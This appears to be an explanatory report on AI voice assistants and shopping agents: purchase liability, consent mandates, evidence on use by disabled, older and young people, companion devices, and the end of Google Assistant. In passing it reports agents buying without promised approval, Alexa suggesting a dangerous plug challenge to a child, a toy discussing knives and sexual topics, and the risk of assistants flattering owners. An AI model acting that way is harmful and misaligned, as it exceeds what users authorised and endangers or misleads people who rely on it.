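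Wells Fargo told its customers in November that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). A bank can't use its terms to remove rights that federal law gives its customers, but where the law is unclear, such a notice will probably strengthen the bank's position.

Agent makers' terms of service usually put the loss from a mistake on the customer. Amazon's conditions of use make account holders responsible for all activity under their account. Meta's general terms have long capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid Meta in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, though Muse may have its own terms.

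Meta says purchases require the user's approval, so the best argument for an owner whose agent bought the shoes without asking would be that the product didn't work as advertised. That argument is weaker if the owner agreed after hearing "your running shoes for $115", even though the summary left out the detail that mattered. On the panel covered by PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney proposed that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, and the maker is the party best able to prevent such errors. But this remains a proposal, and few people will sue over $115.

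**In Britain and the EU**, the owner is much better off. Consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to work out who made the mistake. The shop must refund the price and standard delivery, though the owner may have to pay to send the shoes back. The right has exceptions, including custom-made goods and hotel rooms for particular dates, so an owner in London whose agent booked the wrong weekend could be no better off than one in New York.

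British law also requires companies to provide paid services with reasonable care and skill, and they can't exclude that duty in their terms. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products that go on sale after December 8, 2026, cover software. They provide compensation for injury, property damage and lost data, but not for the price of an item an agent bought by mistake.

| What went wrong | Who probably pays in the US | Who probably pays in Britain | How settled the law is |
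|---|---|---|---|
| The shop sends a different pair from the one ordered | Shop | Shop | Settled |
| The agent orders the wrong pair and the owner approves | Owner, unless the shop takes returns | Shop refunds the price; owner may pay return postage | Mostly settled |
| The agent orders without the approval its maker promised | Owner at first, perhaps with a claim against the maker | Same refund if the owner cancels in time | Right to cancel settled, maker's liability open |
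| A thief uses the card number | Mostly the card issuer or shop | Mostly the card issuer or shop | Settled |

### Recording what the owner agreed to

A bank can see that an agent spent $115, but not what the owner asked for. Several companies are developing standards to provide that information. In September 2025 Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2 records the owner's consent in digitally signed documents called mandates.

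If the owner is present, the shop's software fixes the contents and price of the basket, and the owner signs this "cart mandate", for example with a fingerprint. If the owner wants the agent to buy something later, they first sign an "intent mandate", such as "road running shoes, size 9, up to $120, by Friday". Changing the size or price after signing would invalidate the signature. The card network and issuer also receive a third document, which records that an agent took part and whether the owner was present.

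In the case of the trail shoes, these records could show where the mistake happened. If the intent mandate was for road shoes and the agent bought trail shoes without asking again, the agent went beyond its instructions. If the owner signed a basket containing trail shoes, the shop has strong evidence that the owner agreed to buy them. Who must repay the owner still depends on law, contracts and the card networks' rules.

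Meta and Sierra, the customer-service company behind the τ-Voice leaderboard, are working on a standard called Poppy. Hong reports that it covers how an agent handling purchases or other tasks identifies itself to a business and gets the customer's permission. This could address Amazon's complaint that Muse browses without identifying itself, but Amazon could still refuse agents that identify themselves.

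Spoken approval weakens any such system, because the summary the owner hears may leave out the word "trail" while the document they sign includes it. The signature would then prove that they approved the basket, but not that they knew what was in it. A device with a screen, such as the Muse Charm, could show the owner the details they are signing before it accepts a fingerprint.

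## How do these assistants change daily life?

About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, but no good public count exists of how many regularly use a language-model assistant on one. Evidence on wearable agents is even scarcer. Most of what researchers know about voice assistants in daily life therefore comes from studies of conventional assistants.

### How many people have them

The independent surveys mainly measure device ownership. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 35% had a smart speaker. Edison Research's *The Infinite Dial 2026* (2026), a January survey of 2,050 people aged 12 and over, puts ownership at 39%, up from between 33% and 36% in the previous five years. The rise may have little to do with Alexa+, which Amazon didn't open to all US customers until February.

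The household figure is higher. The research firm Parks Associates found that half of US homes with internet access have a smart speaker or display, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). But TechInsights' *Global Smart Speaker Market Decline Continues* forecasts that shipments will fall 6% this year, partly because people are keeping their old speakers for longer.

The companies publish much bigger numbers, but none of them is a count of regular users.

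| Company figure | What it may include |
|---|---|
| "Tens of millions" joined the Alexa+ trial (Amazon) | People who tried it once and went back to setting timers |
| Over 600 million Alexa devices (Amazon) | Several devices in one home, and devices that nobody uses |
| Over 400 million used Alexa for Shopping in a year (Constantin) | People who typed one question in the shopping app |
| Over 10 million downloads of Muse | People who deleted it the same day |

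The Muse Charm is too new for anyone to know how many buyers will keep carrying it.

### Do timers, music and lights still dominate?

In the best independent logs, people mainly used smart speakers to play music, look things up and control devices. *Music, Search, and IoT* (Ammari et al., 2019) analysed more than 250,000 of these commands from 170 owners of Alexa and Google Home speakers. Comparable public logs from homes with Alexa+ or Gemini for Home are hard to find.

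Amazon's figures for Japan give a rough idea of how people used Alexa just before Alexa+ arrived there. Amazon reported nearly 30 billion interactions over three years, or about 10 billion a year, according to a Japanese news site's coverage of the launch, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026). In the latest year, Amazon counted 2.6 billion smart-home commands, about a quarter of that yearly average, though it may count one "good night" that turns off six lamps as six. Customers also played over 520 million hours of music that year.

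Amazon reports that language models have changed this pattern. In January 2026 it said Alexa+ customers were having twice as many conversations as before, making three times as many purchases and asking for five times as many recipes. In July, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) put overall engagement at two to three times the old level. These increases are probably real, but they are hard to interpret because Amazon didn't give the starting points. Someone who used to set 80 timers a month and ask for one recipe could now ask for five recipes and still mostly set timers. The people who joined a trial were also keener than average, and some of the extra use may be novelty. Amazon lists weather forecasts, recipes, sports scores and timers among the most popular uses of Alexa+ on its Fire TV devices.

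People seem to be using smart speakers more for health. In a 2026 survey cited in EMARKETER's *Smart speakers’ next growth opportunity is health*, 34% of smart-speaker owners used them for health reminders, such as taking medication, up from 21% in 2024. The share who asked health questions rose from 26% to 34%. A missed medication reminder can do far more harm than a missed egg timer, though the two features use much the same code.

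### Blind, deaf and physically disabled people

Smart speakers have proved useful to disabled people, although their makers didn't design them mainly for that purpose. For *Accessibility Came by Accident* (2018), Pradhan, Mehta and Findlater analysed 346 online reviews of Amazon's Echo that mentioned users with disabilities, and interviewed 16 people with visual impairments. They found unexpected uses, such as speech therapy and support for carers. Someone who can't reach a light switch needs only a conventional assistant to turn on a lamp, and has the most to lose if a language model makes that command less dependable.

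Language models add more for blind people, because they can answer questions about what a camera shows. In one small trial surveyed by Gao and colleagues, thirteen blind or low-vision people each tried a system called LifeInsight in six everyday scenarios, and 63 of the 78 attempts succeeded. In others, four blind people filled in paper forms with an assistant's help after some practice, and twelve blind or low-vision people tested a system for collecting parcels from public lockers. The researchers chose these tasks, so the results are a poor guide to how often such systems work over an ordinary week.

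*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) comes closer to ordinary use. In this diary study, 20 blind and low-vision people used an AI app for two weeks. About 22% of its answers were wrong, and it declined to answer another 11% of requests. Participants still found it fairly trustworthy, which is a little worrying because a blind person often can't check an answer without asking someone else. The app told one user that a wall had flyers, notices and a map on it, but it couldn't read the text from a distance. Two-thirds of the diary entries came from living spaces, where people used the app for things like cooking and checking whether food was fresh. Glasses would free their hands for these tasks, but many of the benefits don't require wearing a camera in public.

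Deaf people who speak have a different problem, because speech recognisers often misunderstand deaf speech, as they do some accents. *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) tested an alternative to speaking on an Echo Show. Participants chose from verbs that a language model suggested on a touchscreen and answered any follow-up questions it generated. The model then put together a command for Alexa. Overall, participants found this neither clearly better nor clearly worse than speaking, and individual preferences varied. The method might suit people who can't use speech at all, but the study didn't test that.

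### Older adults living alone

Several studies have found that loneliness fell after older people started using a smart speaker. The studies are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

One of the larger studies followed 291 older adults who lived alone. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely after two months. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how often people used the speaker, so people who were already becoming more sociable or less depressed may have used it more.

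The same review describes a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain. Two groups used a voice assistant twice a day, and loneliness fell significantly only in the group with a fuller routine. Because both groups had an assistant, the study can't show how either would have done without one. *Evaluating Older Adults’ Engagement and Usability With AI-Driven Interventions* appears to describe the same trial. Participants who completed it received $50 in gift cards and kept the speaker, which may have made some more inclined to report a benefit.

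The kind of device may matter too. In a trial listed in *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults*, loneliness on a 1-to-4 scale fell by a median of 0.45 points with a video assistant and 0.15 with an audio-only one. A screen allows video calls to relatives, so part of the benefit could come from those calls. Again, the trial had no comparison group without an assistant.

Many of the other studies are very small. In *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, Yan, Johnson and Jones (2024) gave Echo speakers to 15 people aged 75 or over, asked them to talk to the device at least five times a day, and measured their loneliness before and after four weeks. In a study like this, scores can improve because researchers take an interest in the participants, or because people who join when they feel especially lonely tend to feel better later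 anyway.

Combining studies doesn't remove these weaknesses. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) pooled 17 studies with measurements from before and after the intervention, but nine of them used physical robots. A robot that moves around may affect people quite differently from a smart speaker.

Some older people probably enjoy having a smart speaker and feel less lonely for a few weeks or months. It is much less clear how long this lasts, or whether a radio and a weekly phone call would work just as well. Most of the studies used conventional assistants rather than ones built on language models. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes putting a language-model companion called Robin into Echo Dots in an assisted-living community. Robin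 is meant to start conversations as well as answer requests, but the project is at an early stage.

### People with memory problems

A smart speaker can announce at nine o'clock that it is time to take a pill, even if its owner has forgotten that the reminder exists, while a paper calendar only helps people who remember to look at it.

*Feasibility and Usage of a Virtual Assistant Device* followed 52 housebound older people with cognitive impairment who had just started receiving delivered meals. For the first six weeks they received only the meals. They then used an Echo Show for six weeks at a basic level and six at a more advanced level. They became more comfortable with the device and particularly liked music, reminders and religious content. Their memory, depression and walking speed also improved. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the improvements could have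 come from regular meals or practice at the memory tests.

*Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* reports a randomised trial of 30 people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Fifteen of them each chose two or three goals with a psychologist and a relative or carer, and an Echo Show delivered a programme based on those goals for 12 weeks. The other 15 received a version of usual care. The trial was meant to prepare for a larger one, since groups of 15 are too small to detect anything but a large benefit.

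A language model can also store facts that nobody entered as reminders. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that picks out names, appointments and the locations of objects from recorded conversations. If the owner later asks where they put their keys, the assistant can answer from that record and link to the original conversation. In a pilot with people who had memory loss, privacy was a bigger obstacle to adoption than accuracy.

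Accuracy still matters, because these owners are the least able to notice a mistake. If an assistant wrongly tells someone they haven't taken their heart medicine, they may take it twice. An approval step gives little protection if the owner can't remember what they asked for. A pill dispenser that records when it was opened is safer for tasks like this, as is sending the alert to a carer as well.

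### Children: learning, beliefs and unsuitable answers

There is good evidence that children can learn from a well-designed voice program. In a 2022 study in *Child Development*, Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a person or a voice agent, with or without questions along the way. Questions from the agent improved children's understanding of the story about as much as questions from a person. The researchers wrote the questions and planned the responses for one story, so the result may not apply to a language model that makes up the story as it goes.

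In August, Google added a feature of this kind to Gemini for Home called Storytime, which lets children become characters and change the plot while they listen (Android Authority, 2026). Children may well enjoy it, but there is little evidence about what they learn from it.

Children often believe that these devices have thoughts or feelings. In *The Minds of Machines* (2023), Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 children aged four to eleven about Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. The children attributed more human-like thoughts and emotions to Alexa than to the vacuum, and most thought it was wrong to hit or yell at either one. In *Alexa Doesn't Have That Many Feelings* (2023), Andries and Robertson found that children aged six to eleven tended to overestimate Alexa's intelligence. Both studies predate the current language-model assistants. A device that remembers a child's birthday and asks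 about school could plausibly strengthen such beliefs. Children who overestimate a device are less likely to question its answers.

Some assistants have given dangerous answers. In December 2021, a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. The idea came from a web page written to warn people against it. The girl's mother was in the room, and Amazon fixed the error. Language models can also go wrong over a longer conversation. In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG found that Kumma, a talking teddy bear built on an OpenAI model, would tell testers where to find knives and matches and discuss sexual topics in detail. OpenAI then cut off the toy maker's access to its models.

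Filters help if the device identifies the speaker as a child. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, children whose voices the system recognises always get filtered answers. By default, guests do too, so a child it doesn't recognise should still be covered. However, a child whose voice it mistakes for a parent's may get unfiltered answers. A parent can prevent this by turning on the filter for everyone, if the adults in the house are willing to have their own answers filtered. Filters don't affect what a company stores, which was the issue in the US government's case over children's Alexa recordings.

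### How an assistant becomes a companion

People could become fond of a conventional assistant, though little about it encouraged this. It told everyone the same jokes and usually carried no context from one request to the next. Language-model assistants have several features that could encourage attachment.

A persistent personality makes the assistant feel like the same character each day. Its memory lets it bring up the owner's mother or a job interview, which people normally take as a sign that someone cares. It is always available, even at three in the morning, when a friend would be asleep. It also never asks for help in return or gets tired of a subject, so talking to it may become easier than talking to people.

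At Amazon's Japanese launch of Alexa+, a presenter told the assistant that she was nervous, and it addressed her by her first name and told her she would be fine. It also suggested a dinner based on what two of her guests liked to eat. When she asked it to choose between the Osaka and Hiroshima styles of savoury pancake, it picked Hiroshima, and the presenter, who comes from Hiroshima, said she was pleased. The demonstration was staged, but an assistant that has its owner's hometown on record could easily learn to give flattering answers.

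Wearables can gather far more of this material. In October, Amazon (2026) introduced two new devices from Bee, its brand of AI recorders that turn conversations into summaries and reminders. Owners can connect Bee to Alexa+, which gives a home speaker access to notes on conversations they had elsewhere. Amazon says Bee deletes the audio after processing it, but the assistant can still use the information extracted from it.

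The Friend pendant was designed for companionship rather than tasks such as booking tables or managing a calendar. It is a $129 plastic disc that hangs from a cord, listens throughout the day and texts comments to the owner's phone, often unprompted. In September 2025, the company spent over $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway, and people scrawled on many of them, calling the pendant surveillance or urging readers to find real friends. Two WIRED reporters who wore it called their review *I Hate My Friend*. They found it condescending, and someone at a party accused one of them of wearing a wire. The company had reportedly sold only about 3,000 pendants by that autumn.

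The graffiti is good evidence that many people disliked the idea of the Friend pendant, but few of them had worn one. It doesn't show whether the pendant makes its owners less lonely or more dependent on it, and controlled studies of the pendant are hard to find.

### What studies of loneliness and dependence have found

The closest large experiment used ChatGPT on ordinary phones and computers. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use it for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. At first, voice users seemed somewhat less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but this advantage shrank among the heaviest users. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people.

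The researchers assigned the kind of chatbot at random, but not how long people spent with it, so heavy use might cause loneliness, or lonely people might use a chatbot more. Every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether having one helped or harmed people overall.

Short-term results are more encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and that the benefit recurred each day over a week. They tested a text chatbot, which people have to open an app to use, whereas a pendant can start a conversation itself. That could make a pendant more comforting, harder to ignore or more annoying, and an experiment with text can't determine which.

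So far, only a minority of people use even chatbots for companionship. In the Pew Research Center survey, 10% of US adults used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Similar figures for speakers and wearables would be useful, especially for the oldest owners. *Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) studied smart speakers among very old people in supported housing, and its title suggests how strong the sense of company can be. For someone who has outlived most of their friends, some attachment to a speaker may be a reasonable trade for that company.

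US state laws on companion chatbots apply to some of these devices. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, that they are talking to an AI. The law exempts a stand-alone voice-controlled speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations and isn't likely to provoke emotional responses. A conventional assistant qualifies easily. Alexa+ is less clear because it remembers its owner and offers encouragement, and Friend probably doesn't qualify. New York's similar law covers systems that remember earlier conversations and ask unprompted questions about feelings.

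### Paying for an assistant that the maker can change

Voice assistants used to come free with the speaker, but full access to Alexa+ now requires Prime membership or a monthly fee, which Amazon plans to set at 3,000 yen in Japan after the trial there. Google doesn't charge for timers, music, lights or ordinary questions, but Gemini Live requires a Google Home Premium subscription. The more expensive Premium plan adds spoken searches of home camera footage and a daily summary of what the cameras recorded. Subscribers may still see adverts. Consumer Reports found Alexa+ mostly good but complained about full-screen adverts on the Echo Show.

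The maker can also take away features that people already have. Google Assistant let owners ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Google". In late 2025, Android Authority reported that people who switched to Gemini for Home lost this feature unless they paid. By August 2026, Google's help page listed it as free again. Early users also complained of trouble with timers and calls to contacts. One Android Authority reviewer found replies slightly slower, but he thought the more capable assistant was worth the delay.

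Some devices stop working altogether, as Humane's Ai Pin did. This is harder on owners who have become attached to their device. In December 2024 the company behind Moxie, a $799 talking robot for young children, announced that it was closing and that the robot would lose its cloud service. Parents had to explain to their children why Moxie would stop talking. The company later released software that lets technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

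### What happens when Google Assistant ends

Google will retire Google Assistant on speakers and smart displays on August 2, 2027. It has promised that Gemini will be available on all devices, but Schenck expects problems with some older ones, so what people lose will depend on which speakers they have. Walker (2026) reports in *Poll* that the separate Nest app closes sooner, on January 25.

| Device | With Gemini for Home |
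|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker (2026), Nest Audio, Nest Mini (2nd generation), Home Mini, both generations of Nest Hub, Nest Hub Max | All features, including Gemini Live with a subscription |
| Original Google Home, Home Max, Nest Wifi point | Most features, but no Gemini Live |
| Most other companies' speakers and displays | Basic features as Google extends support; no Gemini Live, and some special functions may go |
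| Sonos speakers | Sonos's own voice commands can stop working; proper support is still to come |

The lack of Gemini Live isn't strictly a loss, because Google Assistant never had it. Owners of other companies' speakers face the bigger risk. In *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, Grush (2026) found that most of his equipment carried over, but one cheap smart plug stopped working. His JBL display stayed on Google Assistant and could still control the home, but it failed to understand more of his other requests than before. He recommends that people with Google's own speakers switch now and that Sonos owners wait.

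To switch, the owner opens the Google Home app, taps their profile picture, then "Home settings", and follows the prompts to set up Gemini for Home. If the option isn't there, they may need to request early access. In August the service supported ten languages and covered 20 countries, but not Brazil, India or South Korea. It also didn't support work accounts. Google therefore has much left to do before the deadline.

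When one person switches to Gemini, the assistant changes for everyone in the home, and Google doesn't let the household switch back. It is worth checking first that the lights, plugs and speakers people depend on most will work with Gemini, perhaps by trying the same models in a friend's home. This matters especially for someone like the adult with Down syndrome in *Interacting with Alexa*, who may have spent months learning how to phrase requests for the old assistant.
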